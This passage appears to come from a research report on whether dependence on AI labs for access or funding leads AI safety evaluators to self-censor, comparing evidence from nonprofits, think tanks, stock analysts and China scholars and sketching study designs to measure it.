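For a follow-up, *Hide or Speak*, Maulbeck and Armey (2026) invited executives at 233 foundations to complete an anonymous, encrypted survey between July and September 2025. Only 41 (18%) responded. Of these, 40% had spoken publicly against the attacks on philanthropy. When asked what was stopping their institutions from responding to the political situation, respondents most often chose uncertainty about how to respond effectively (41%). This resembles Penney's account of people who are unsure what to do and look to their peers, though the question covered any response, not only public criticism.

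### Policy analysts and their funders

Nuclear-weapons policy is a closer parallel to AI safety than federally funded health research or American charities, because think-tank analysts write about the conduct of the governments and companies that pay them. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examined the published funding sources of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks. All of them took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons systems, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both.

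In 2020 and 2021, researchers interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted censoring themselves, and all nine thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. One analyst, asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time".

Seven or eight out of nine is a high proportion, but it is not an estimate for the whole field. The researchers found some interviewees by asking others for suggestions, and they were studying how funding affects research, not how common the effects are. Some interviewees had left their jobs because they felt they lacked intellectual freedom, which gave them more reason than most to discuss the subject.

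The grant managers gave evidence of funders' motives, which surveys of dependent people can't provide. One, at a defence contractor, said the company gave grants partly in the hope that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". So at least some funders wanted silence and expected to get it without asking, but this doesn't show that AI labs think the same way.

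Direct intervention was rarer. One researcher resigned after a think tank cancelled their project, and said the director had blamed pressure from the project's main funder. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly cancelled its grants. The interviewee was sure the donor did this because the think tank had criticized nuclear deterrence.

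The interviews also suggest that the terms of support matter. One analyst felt more secure because their main funder could not easily withdraw its money. One thought that having several donors increased intellectual freedom, whereas another said that trying to satisfy them all reduced arguments to a banal consensus. Evaluators that work with several labs could face either outcome, but METR, whose arrangements are informal, lacks the security of a funder that cannot easily withdraw.

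Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that self-censorship was less important than what they call filtering. Funders choose which analysts and questions to support, so people whose views they like are more likely to get jobs and stay in the field. These people may believe everything they write, in which case a survey about holding back would miss filtering completely. AI labs could produce the same result by giving early access to evaluators whose outlook they already like, even if no evaluator censored itself.

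### Who doesn't answer, and what no one can answer

People who are afraid to criticize a gatekeeper may also be afraid to tell a researcher so. Three people refused to take part in Kempner's study because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Eight others were keen to participate. Kempner thought her figures probably underestimated self-censorship and overestimated how much the controversy had emboldened people.

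The missing answers could change these results a lot. The 51% who removed words are about 42 of the 82 respondents. If none of the 80 people who didn't answer had removed words, the share among all 162 would be 26%, and if all 80 had, it would be 75%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could be some way above or below 51%. Maulbeck and Armey invited 233 people, and their 40% is about 16 of those who answered. The same calculation gives a range of 7% to 89%, so their figure is very weak evidence about foundations in general. They don't claim otherwise, and they warn that the climate of fear may itself have kept people from answering.

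Surveys can show that people report fear and say they change what they write because of it, but not whether the fear is justified. Researchers can ask about penalties people have suffered, as they did in one survey of China scholars, but people who kept quiet have no penalty to report. Whether they would have been penalized for speaking up depends on the gatekeeper, who usually isn't surveyed.

### An open threat and a company that has asked for nothing

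The 2025 figures for American nonprofits are probably a poor guide to how many AI safety organizations hold back. The government had named the programmes it wanted to end, so a nonprofit that deleted the word "equity" was partly obeying a public demand. AI safety organizations are said to hold back without any lab demanding it.

They also suggest that dependence alone isn't enough to silence people. Gibbons told Nonprofit Quarterly that progressive organizations quickly voiced opposition when Trump first took office in 2017 and kept speaking out through that term. Many of them must have relied on federal money then too. The difference by 2025 was apparently that the threat was more severe, although Gibbons also thought that some organizations had taken the election result as a rebuke.

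A lab can retaliate against an evaluator mainly by refusing to cooperate. A government can withdraw benefits, but it can also investigate an organization that never asked it for anything. Congress even considered creating a power to revoke nonprofits' tax-exempt status, though it dropped the provision from the bill. In this respect, an evaluator has less to fear from a lab than a nonprofit has from the government.

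In another respect, an evaluator with no formal agreement with a lab has less protection than a nonprofit that depends on federal grants. Nonprofits won a court injunction against the freeze on federal grants, and others sued on free-speech grounds. The evaluator has no comparable recourse if a lab stops sending it models. The First Amendment doesn't restrain private companies, and a lab may never announce what it dislikes.

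The nuclear-policy interviews are therefore a better comparison than the 2025 surveys. Most of the analysts interviewed said they adjusted to what they supposed a funder wanted, without being told to. The interviews make the claim about AI safety plausible, but they can't show how common self-censorship is in that field, particularly because organizations such as METR refuse the kind of funding that all the analysts' think tanks accepted.

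### What a survey of AI safety staff would have to ask

None of these surveys covers AI safety organizations. The research for this section did not include a completed search for one that does, so one may exist. Some people in the field have described their own experience, but a survey would be needed to show how common it is.

A useful questionnaire would ask about particular acts, such as whether someone had removed or softened a criticism of a lab in the past year despite believing it was correct. Anyone who said yes would choose from reasons such as weak evidence, a confidentiality agreement, a preference for raising the matter privately and fear of losing access. They would also say whether anyone at the lab, or one of their own funders, had suggested the change. Without that question, the results would mix self-censorship with obedience, as the figures for American nonprofits do.

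Anonymity would be harder to provide for evaluators than it was for the 340 communications staff, because there are so few evaluators that a person's job and the size of their organization could identify them. A survey technique called randomized response can help with this. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No one can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, but researchers can still estimate the true share from the total. If 28 of 40 people say yes, about 20 of them probably did so because of the coin. That leaves 8 yeses out of roughly 20 truthful answers, or 40%.

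The disadvantage is that chance affects the result much more. With 40 respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 68%. A reasonably precise answer would need several hundred respondents, so a survey would probably have to include university researchers, think tanks and training programmes as well as evaluators, although these groups have quite different ties to labs.

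## Records of behaviour: does dependence change what people say?

NCRP's count of edited home pages didn't rely on anyone's candour, but it didn't show why the foundations made the changes. Researchers can better judge the cause if they know when an organization began to depend on someone and what it said before and after. Public records show both for American nonprofits that take money from companies.

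### Company grants and comments to regulators

US federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. Companies and nonprofits often comment on the same rule, and most agencies post the comments on a public website. Companies' charitable foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on a tax form that anyone can inspect.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined these records for 2003 to 2016. The data covered 892 large companies that had commented on at least one rule, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant from a large company's foundation. Regulators may give a nonprofit's opinion extra weight because they expect it to have different interests from business. The researchers wanted to know whether the grants made the nonprofits less independent.

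The researchers first measured how often a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule in the same year. This happens in 0.175% of all possible pairings, because most companies and nonprofits have nothing in common. The rate is 1.17 percentage points higher among pairs with a grant from the same year or the year before. But a drug company naturally funds health charities, and both would comment on health rules even without a grant. So the researchers also compared each pair with itself, to see whether the two commented together more often around a grant than in their other years. This reduced the difference to 0.13 points, which is still a 76% increase over the average rate but only about a ninth of the raw difference. Most of the raw difference came from which companies fund which nonprofits, much like the filtering that Egeland and Pelopidas described among nuclear-policy analysts.

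The researchers also checked the timing. If a company and a nonprofit were simply growing closer, joint comments would be more common just before a grant as well as just after it. In their strictest comparison, joint comments were more common after a grant but not before one.

Joint comments don't show that anyone changed position, so Bertrand and colleagues measured how similar the company's and the nonprofit's comments were. They turned each comment into a list of numbers summarizing its words, with more weight on rare words, and calculated how close the two lists were. After a grant, the same pair's comments were more similar by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which on a bell curve would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero.

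Two comments can use the same words and still disagree, so the researchers also compared tone, using a list of negative words that finance researchers had adapted for business documents. Grants made no consistent difference to how closely a nonprofit's tone matched the company's. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that grantees weren't borrowing the company's words to argue against it. But the result also gives no sign that grantees softened their tone to suit the donor, which is one effect self-censorship would have. A word list is a crude measure and could have missed a modest softening.

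Bertrand and colleagues mention that Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States, but dropped the effort in 2010 after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but started to describe the evidence as "unclear" around the time of a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation. People collect such cases because they are striking, so they can't show how common the pattern is. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of large companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated.

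### Did the money change minds or find friends?

Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. In the first, which they call "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. In the second, which they call facilitation, a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a rule and funds it so that it can afford to comment, and the nonprofit does not censor itself.

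The same pair's comments grow more alike after a grant, so facilitation can't just mean that companies fund their usual allies. The company would have to give money when the nonprofit happens to agree with it. To test this, the researchers compared only comments to the same agency, by companies in the same industry and nonprofits of the same type. Comments were still more similar after a grant, by 3.2% of a standard deviation, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers suggest that companies are unlikely to aim their grants so precisely. But they also say that large companies have staff in Washington who monitor agencies every day, so some aiming seems possible.

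In a 2018 version of their paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues concluded that companies strategically use grants to "induce" nonprofits to make favourable comments, but in the published article they call the evidence "circumstantial". The later wording fits the results better, because the effect on the number of joint comments is fairly solid but the effect on their content is small and uncertain.

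Under either explanation, a regulator who doesn't know about the money could be misled. If a company pays for ten sympathetic comments that their writers sincerely believe, the regulator sees what look like ten independent opinions and can't tell that the company helped choose them. This is less of a problem with an evaluator such as METR, which discloses that labs give it free tokens, so readers can take that into account.

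The method is also poor at detecting silence, because researchers can compare the content of comments only when both sides have commented. Suppose a company's grants led some nonprofits to drop critical comments and had no effect on friendly ones. The remaining comments would look more like the company's, even though no nonprofit had changed the wording of its comments. Grants were associated with more joint comments overall, so silence can't have been the main result, but it could account for part of the increase in similarity. The same problem would arise if an AI evaluator deleted a paragraph about shortened testing.

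### Why government money doesn't seem to silence nonprofits

In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) used two unrelated sets of data and found no sign that government funding makes nonprofits less politically active.

A 1998 survey asked 1,236 American religious congregations about eight political activities, including registering voters, organizing a march and inviting a candidate to speak. About 3% of the congregations received government money for social services. Of those that did, 59% had done at least one of the activities, compared with 41% of the others. After Chaves and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, theology, members' income and involvement in the local community, funded congregations were still more likely to have done each activity, and the difference was statistically significant for four of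 them.

The other set covered nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul, starting with 229 in 1980, with four more rounds by 1994. The researchers could test whether government money in one period predicted lobbying in the next, and from the second round on they could control for earlier lobbying. Three of their twelve estimates showed significantly more lobbying among funded organizations, and the other nine showed no clear effect.

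Some nonprofits may still have been afraid. Chaves and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that they weren't allowed to lobby if they took government money. They argue that other forces offset the fear. A nonprofit with a government contract has something to lobby for, such as a higher rate of payment. The government also depends on nonprofits to deliver services, so an agency that dropped a critic might struggle to replace it.

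Evaluators have some of this protection, because there are few of them and a lab that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims needs somebody credible to check them. But the lab's dependence is probably weaker than the government's. A city that stops paying for a homeless shelter soon has people on the street, while a lab that stops sending models to an evaluator can usually release them anyway.

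Only seven of the funded congregations in these data got more than 10% of their income from the government. Chaves and colleagues found no point at which heavy dependence starts to reduce activity, but they warn that they may have had too few heavily dependent organizations to detect one. An evaluator may get all of its early access from labs even if it gets none of its income from them.

Jiahuan Lu's later meta-analysis, *Fear the Government?* (2016), pooled 218 estimates from 38 studies and also found a slight positive association between how much government money a nonprofit receives and how much policy advocacy it does. But NGOs on the European Union's lobbying register tend to spend less on lobbying when governments provide a larger share of their budgets.

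### Counting advocacy misses what it says

All of these researchers measured how much advocacy took place, and Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what it was about. A nonprofit that stopped criticizing a city's housing policy and started lobbying for a bigger contract would look just as active as before in their data.

Chaves and colleagues describe some large African American churches in Chicago that depended on the patronage of Mayor Richard Daley. One researcher traced the churches' relative passivity during the civil rights movement to that dependence. Chaves and colleagues note that patronage can discourage criticism of the patron while encouraging voter drives and rallies that support him. A survey that counted the churches' political activities might therefore have rated them as very active.

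Chaves and colleagues reply that they found the same pattern for marches and demonstrations, which seem less likely to be self-interested than lobbying. They add that if funding had made organizations less active, some would presumably have stopped altogether, and this would have shown up in the answers to their yes-or-no questions. The first reply helps a little, although people can also march for something their funder wants. The second addresses the amount of advocacy but not its target.

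This weakness would matter even more in AI safety. An evaluator with access to a lab's models has more to write about, so it will publish more about that lab. Most of the evaluations that METR lists were done in partnership with the developer. Someone who counted reports would conclude that ties to labs make evaluators more outspoken, even if every report had left out its harshest paragraph.

### A chill in Wikipedia traffic

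Jonathon Penney, whose theory of conformity was discussed earlier, had previously measured a chilling effect without asking people about it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious.

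Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the Snowden revelations. The Washington Times (2016) lists "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" among the topics. According to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, the topics came from a US government department, so Penney didn't choose them to suit his hypothesis. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

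Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal, and nobody had threatened Wikipedia's readers. Unlike people answering a questionnaire, they didn't know a researcher would study them, so they had no reason to appear braver or more frightened than they were.

The main objection is that other things also changed in 2013. Interest in terrorism depends on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing happened that April. Readers might have looked up bombs in the spring and lost interest by the summer even without Snowden's leaks. The fall was larger for topics that people rated as more sensitive, which makes this less likely, because fading curiosity wouldn't obviously follow those ratings. But the most sensitive topics may also be the ones where interest depends most on the news. Penney himself writes that chilling effects interact with events such as wars.

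Traffic figures also don't show whether readers went elsewhere for the same topics or hid their identity while reading. If some did, the public lost less information than the 30% fall suggests. An evaluator that deletes a criticism gives up part of its purpose, which is a much greater loss than not reading a web page. The size of the fall is therefore almost no help in predicting how much AI safety organizations censor themselves.

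Researchers could borrow the method of studying a sudden public event. If a lab openly cut off a critic, researchers could compare what other evaluators wrote about that lab in the months before and after. This would test whether organizations become more cautious after seeing what happens to others, but it requires a lab to punish someone in public.

### A before-and-after study of AI safety organizations

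For a more general test, researchers could best copy Bertrand and colleagues' comparison. They would look at how an organization treats a lab before and after a tie between them begins, and use its treatment of other labs as a check. They would have to measure silence instead of similarity of wording.

The study would start from a list of events that any organization could have criticized, such as the release of a model or a change to a lab's safety policy. For each event, a panel would write down the shortfalls that were evident from public documents. In the earlier example of the lab that promised six weeks of testing, the panel would include the ten days only if the lab had disclosed them. That way, a confidentiality agreement couldn't explain why an organization didn't mention a shortfall.

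Researchers would then collect everything each organization published about the event within, say, two months. They would remove the organizations' names and ask readers to judge whether each text mentions each shortfall, and how severely. An organization that published nothing would count as having mentioned none of them.

Suppose an organization mentions 50% of the listed shortfalls at every lab, then gets early access to one lab's models. Over the next two years, it mentions 30% of that lab's shortfalls and 45% of the other labs'. The 5-point drop at the other labs may have happened because the organization became busier. The additional 15-point drop at the lab that gave it access is the part associated with that access.

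| What the study needs | Where researchers could find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when each tie began and ended | Organizations' disclosures, labs' release documents | Confidentiality rules hide some ties |
| Events open to criticism | Model releases, changes to safety policies | Organizations have different remits |
| Shortfalls visible to everyone | Labs' promises and published reports | The panel may disagree about what counts |
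| What each organization said | Websites, reports, archived pages | Private criticism leaves no public record |

Even a clear fall in criticism after an organization forms a tie with a lab wouldn't prove that the organization was afraid to speak. A tie also gives it private information, which may reassure it, and a contact at the lab, which makes private persuasion easier. And a lab may offer access just as the organization is coming round to the lab's opinion. Bertrand and colleagues faced the same problem with companies that choose when to donate.

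Their check on timing would be harder to interpret here. They took it as reassuring that comments didn't change before the money arrived. But an evaluator that hopes for access might soften its reports in advance, which would also be self-censorship but would look the same as a lab choosing an organization that already agreed with it. Spillover could also make the 15 points too low, since an organization that thinks every lab is watching how it treats its partner may go easier on all of them.

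The biggest obstacle is probably the small number of organizations. Suppose researchers find fifteen ties with known starting dates, and ten shortfalls before each date and ten after. That gives 150 chances to criticize before the ties began and 150 after. If the rate of criticism fell from 50% to 35%, they could probably detect the fall, because the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. The real margin would be wider, because one organization's reports tend to resemble each other and the comparison with other labs adds uncertainty. Researchers could not detect an effect as small as the one Bertrand and colleagues found on content. That estimate used about 71,000 pairs of comments, and even with independent observations, researchers would need more than 2,000 on each side to tell a difference of that size from chance.

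So a study of evaluators alone could detect only a large effect. Researchers could include university groups, think tanks and training programmes that receive money or free usage from a lab, as long as the researchers can date the support. Government consultations on AI rules would also help, because labs and many other organizations respond to the same questions, and the original method would apply almost unchanged. But a response shows whether an organization shares a lab's views on policy, and may not mention that lab's conduct.

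A lab could make the comparison much cleaner if it gave out some of its free usage by lottery among qualified applicants. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so researchers could compare their later criticism of the lab without worrying that the lab had chosen applicants who were already friendly to it. The losers might still hold back if they planned to apply again.

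## Records of penalties: do critics lose access in other fields?

A lottery for free usage could show whether access changes what people say about a lab, but not how often the lab cuts off its critics, which was p in the decision example. Researchers have tried to measure similar penalties among financial analysts who rate companies and foreign scholars who study China.

### Analysts and the managers they rate

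Brokerage firms employ analysts to forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. Analysts want to talk to the managers of the companies they rate, and those managers can read the ratings. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts, who said that private phone calls were their most useful contact with senior managers and that strong relationships with management were fundamental to their success.

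A manager who resents a bad rating can make an analyst's job harder. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto gave examples such as ignoring the analyst's calls, cancelling meetings and refusing to answer questions. Outsiders can't observe most of this, so Matsumoto and her colleague Shuping Chen looked for its effects on analysts' forecasts.

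*Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006) is based on the reasoning that an analyst who gets more information from managers will forecast profits more accurately than other analysts do. It compares each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a recommendation, using about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who gave more favourable recommendations improved more afterwards, and those who downgraded a company improved significantly less than those who upgraded one. The university's account of the study gives no figure for the gap.

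Managers' favouritism is one explanation. Another is that analysts who upgrade a company have become more interested in it and work harder on their forecasts. Or a manager may have started sharing good news shortly before the upgrade, in which case the information led to the rating and wasn't a reward for it.

A change in the law helps to separate these explanations. In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought in Regulation Fair Disclosure, which prohibits listed companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found the gap before the rule but no statistical evidence of it afterwards. If analysts who upgraded a stock had simply been working harder, the gap would presumably have continued.

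However, only 21 of the study's 106 months came after the rule, so it could have missed a smaller bias. The stock market was also falling for most of those 21 months, which may have changed how managers and analysts dealt with each other. The university said only that the rule "may be marginally effective".

The rule also left managers a way to favour certain analysts in public. On earnings calls, managers can choose which analysts ask questions. Everyone hears the answers, but they are worth most to the person asking. For example, an analyst who has worked out everything about a retailer except its rent can ask about rent, and a competitor who lacks the other figures can do less with the answer.

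Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied US calls from 2002 to 2005, after the rule. He found that analysts with more favourable ratings were more likely to ask a question, and that downgrading a company reduced an analyst's access. The effects varied with the analyst's prestige. *Playing Favorites* (2025) confirms the pattern and describes an April 2007 call by Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. The company let only a few of the eleven analysts who covered it take part.

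Managers may also choose analysts for the quality of their questions. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) attributes being among the first to ask partly to skill and partly to connections with management. Skill can't easily explain the effect of downgrades, since an analyst doesn't become less skilled overnight. But an analyst who has just told clients to sell may have less reason to ask anything. In a study of how often analysts from ethnic minorities take part in these calls, Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) found evidence that participation depends on analysts' own choices as well as managers'. Transcripts usually don't show who wanted to ask a question but didn't.

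Access to managers was still valuable to analysts after 2000. Markov and Subasi (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, examined investor conferences hosted by brokerages, where analysts can meet managers. Brokerages that hosted a company at these conferences issued more accurate and timely forecasts about it than brokerages that didn't.

These studies are fairly good evidence that some managers favour friendly analysts. The penalties are mild, and each one looks like an ordinary inconvenience. Chen and Matsumoto needed thousands of recommendations to detect a pattern that no single analyst could have proved. An evaluator who waits longer for a lab's replies after a critical report has no such data, and couldn't tell whether the lab's staff were annoyed or just busy.

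### Scholars who need visas and archives

Foreign scholars of China depend on the Chinese authorities for visas, archives and permission to do fieldwork. In 2018 Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, emailed 1,967 social scientists and historians who studied China from North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. They received 562 complete responses (28.6%). The survey asked about thirteen kinds of obstacle over the previous ten years, including these:

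| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An archive refused entry or withheld materials | 21% |
| Authorities contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about the scholar's work | 12% |
| Authorities questioned the scholar ("invited to tea") | 9% |
| Authorities pressed the scholar to cooperate with them | 6% |
| Difficulty getting a visa (scholars who were not Chinese citizens) | 5% |
| Temporary detention or physical intimidation | 2.5% |
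| The scholar believed China had banned them | 2% |

Most respondents (57%) reported no such experience. Among historians, 41% had trouble with archives. Many of these refusals may have been unrelated to what the scholar had written, because archivists usually gave reasons such as digitization. One respondent could never tell whether officials disliked the topic, disliked foreigners or just didn't want the extra work.

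Severe penalties were therefore rare, yet 70% of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the China field, and only 7% disagreed. The 70% were giving an opinion about their field, while the table counts what happened to individuals, so what respondents did in their own work is a better comparison. Almost half (49%) had described a project differently when in China, 24% had moved a project's focus to something less sensitive, and 15.5% had dropped a project because of its sensitivity. The last group is about 87 people, roughly seven times the 12 who believed they were on a blacklist. The ratio is approximate because the question about dropped projects covered respondents' whole careers.

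Many respondents said they also made these changes to protect Chinese colleagues and interviewees, who risked more than they did. Some scholars called this an ethical duty and objected to the word "self-censorship". People in AI safety could face a smaller version of this problem if a criticism would reveal which lab employee had talked to them. They might stay silent even if they didn't care about their own access.

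Respondents also distinguished between their research and their public comments. They all objected to altering findings to please the authorities, but they disagreed about whether it is wrong for a scholar to decline to write a critical newspaper article. An evaluator's job is largely to inform the public, so this distinction is less of an excuse for an evaluator who stays silent.

Rory Truex, one of the two researchers, later rejected as a "false narrative" the claim that the field as a whole minces its words to secure visas, and wrote in *Researching China in Hard Times* that such accusations do tremendous damage. His position is compatible with the survey, since people can regard self-censorship as a problem without thinking that everyone does it. He also doubted that the 2018 figures still held, because the pandemic had stopped most travel and relations between China and the United States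 had changed.

### A snake that seldom moves

In his 2002 essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (available on ChinaFile), Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, described how rare penalties can quiet many people. He compared Chinese censorship to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The snake normally doesn't move, but the people below keep making small adjustments to stay safe, and in time these feel natural to them.

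Link argues that the authorities keep the limits vague on purpose. Soviet censors had handbooks listing forbidden phrases, but Chinese writers and editors have to judge the risk themselves. In 2001 China arrested two sociologists with ties to the United States, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, and accused them of collecting "internal" documents. Many other scholars collected such documents and had no trouble. Link says that if the authorities had explained exactly what the two had done wrong, others could have avoided doing it and carried on with their work. Because they didn't, anyone could be arrested next. One young professor cancelled a research trip because she had no idea what kind of behaviour caused trouble, even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907.

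A vague accusation also leads people to give up more, since they don't know which of their activities is dangerous. In 1999 an American scholar turned down a television interview about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government had begun to suppress. Nobody had threatened him, but he knew that foreigners who displeased the authorities could lose visas or access to archives, and he didn't want to lose his fieldwork.

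Link relied mostly on stories about people he knew, so his essay can't show how common such decisions were. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Researching China from Japan*. They counted at least eight publicly known cases between 2013 and 2024 in which Japan-based scholars of China disappeared or were held by the authorities in mainland China. Of the 362 scholars in Japan who responded to their March 2025 survey, about 32% said these cases had influenced their choice of research topics, though only 3% had themselves faced physical threats or temporary detention.

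A fuller report on the same survey, by Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, describes how the caution spreads to people who have published nothing. Of the respondents who supervised graduate students, 43% had advised them to think about a topic's political sensitivity or to reconsider the topic. Even among literature scholars, who met few obstacles themselves, 24% had done so. Staff at an AI safety training programme could pass on their caution about labs in the same way, and students might take it for ordinary good judgment.

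One respondent had known a diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Tokyo for decades. The diplomat sent the scholar a warning through a mutual acquaintance, saying he was disappointed in their current views. Pressure from a lab employee would look more like this than like an arrest, since a researcher at a lab could tell a friend at an evaluator much the same thing over dinner.

As with American nonprofits, the comparison with labs is limited because a government can do far more harm than a lab. It is reasonable to stay quiet over a tiny chance of prison, but not over an equally tiny chance of losing free tokens. Labs may also be vague without intending to frighten anyone, because informal arrangements are quicker to make. But the intention makes little difference to an evaluator that doesn't know what would offend a lab.

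The Wire China reports that Link has been banned from mainland China since 1996. Another banned foreign writer calls such bans "very rare" in ChinaFile's *Banned in China*. Greitens and Truex suggest that a blacklisted scholar may feel there is nothing left to lose, whereas one with a delayed visa has a reason to stay cautious. If this applies to labs, an evaluator that gets slower replies after a critical report may hold back more than one that a lab has dropped altogether.

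### Why a low rate of penalties can mislead

Only about 2% of scholars in the China survey thought China had banned them, but that doesn't show that scholars worry too much. The survey counted penalties among people who had already decided what to research and publish. If the people in most danger kept quiet, the count omits the penalties they would otherwise have received.

Suppose 100 organizations each have one criticism of a gatekeeper. Eighty have mild criticisms, which the gatekeeper would punish 1% of the time. The other 20 have severe criticisms, which it would punish 40% of the time. These 20 have a good idea of the risk, so 18 of them say nothing.

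| | Mild criticism | Severe criticism | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of a penalty | 1% | 40% | |
| Number that publish | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Expected penalties | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Expected penalties if everyone published | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |

An outsider would count 82 published criticisms and one or two penalties, a rate of about 2%. The 18 organizations that stayed silent had a 40% chance of being penalized if they published, so the rate would have been 8.8% if all 100 had published.

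In the earlier decision example, the true rate was also 2%, but the fear was groundless. Here, an organization with a severe criticism would be right to expect a loss of 16 (40% of 40) and should stay silent unless the criticism is worth more than that. So the same recorded rate can come from accurate fear or from groundless fear, which silence never corrects.

Researchers could do better by calculating the rate separately for severe criticisms. In the example, this would give the correct rate of 40% on average, but from only two cases, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. When a gatekeeper deters more of its harshest critics, researchers have fewer cases that show how it would treat them.

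Real records probably have this gap. According to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, only 4% of analysts' recommendations from 1995 to 2001 were "underperform" or "sell". Analysts may have had several reasons for this, including a wish to stay on good terms with managers. Chen and Matsumoto could study only the ratings that analysts issued, so an analyst who privately thought "sell" but wrote "hold" looks the same in their data as one who believed "hold".

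Greitens and Truex quote a survey respondent who had seen many publications very critical of China but couldn't know "how many pieces were never submitted for review". They drew part of their mailing list from recent conference programmes and a journal's authors, so a scholar who had left the field after a ban was less likely to receive the survey.

Survey figures can also be too high. Ito and colleagues warn that scholars who have had trouble may be more likely to answer. If nobody who didn't answer Greitens and Truex's email believed they were under a ban, the share among all 1,967 recipients would be 0.6%. The selection effect also doesn't show that fear is justified. Someone could use it to defend any amount of caution, because missing cases are consistent with any assumption about them. Supporting the fear requires evidence of how gatekeepers have treated the severe critics who did speak.

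### Which of these conditions apply to AI labs

Penalties seem more likely when the critic depends on a single gatekeeper, when the gatekeeper can refuse access without giving a reason, and when no rule stops it from favouring friendly people. The studies test only the third condition directly, by comparing analysts before and after October 2000.

| Condition | Company managers | Chinese authorities | AI labs |
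|---|---|---|---|
| Only one gatekeeper | Partly: analysts can cover other companies | Largely: one state controls visas, though local archives differ | Partly: evaluators can work with other labs |
| Can refuse without giving a reason | Yes, for example when choosing who asks questions | Yes | Yes, where access is informal |
| No rule against favouring friends | Not since 2000 for private information | Yes, in practice | Yes for METR, which has reported no formal commitments of access |

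An evaluator that one lab drops can still test other labs' models, whereas a scholar who can't get a visa for mainland China has no substitute for going there. The evaluator's position would be much closer to the scholar's if several labs dropped it.

Labs probably have at least as much discretion over access as company managers do. Managers must release important information to everyone or to no one, but a lab can legally give a model to one evaluator and refuse it to another. The lab may have good reasons to refuse, such as doubts about an evaluator's security, which would also make a penalty hard to recognize.

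An AI version of Regulation Fair Disclosure could require a lab that gives one evaluator early access to offer it to every evaluator that meets published standards. This rule would remove the reward for being friendly, but each additional evaluator would raise the risk of a leak, and a lab might respond by giving nobody early access. Mayew's results suggest that labs would also find other ways to favour friends, such as answering their questions first.

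If Link is right about vagueness, a smaller change could also help. A lab could publish its grounds for ending access, such as leaking confidential information, and agree to give a written reason each time. It would still decide whom to work with. But an evaluator that had kept the lab's information confidential would know that a harsh report was not one of the published grounds, and if the lab dropped it anyway, the evaluator could point out that the lab had broken its own rules.

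## Testimony from people in AI safety

People in AI safety have to guess what a lab or a funder would punish, though evaluators would have to guess much less if labs published their grounds for ending access. Several people have publicly described how they guess. Most of them wrote in online discussions, many on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers argue. Nearly all of them had something at stake, and they described other people's silence more often than their own.

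### Jobs, money, status and "good judgment"

In 2024, a LessWrong user called Akash described criticism of labs as an under-incentivized public good. Everyone gains when somebody examines a lab's plans or points out a broken commitment, but the critic bears the downsides, and Akash thought there were four.

Many people who enter AI safety hope to work at a lab one day and believe that labs won't hire them if they are known for criticizing labs. Akash thought they were right, and that strong criticism therefore comes only from people who have given up on such jobs. He also wrote that the labs and one large funder, Open Philanthropy, controlled much of the field's money. When money became scarcer, he noticed a change in how people talked about the labs and Open Philanthropy.

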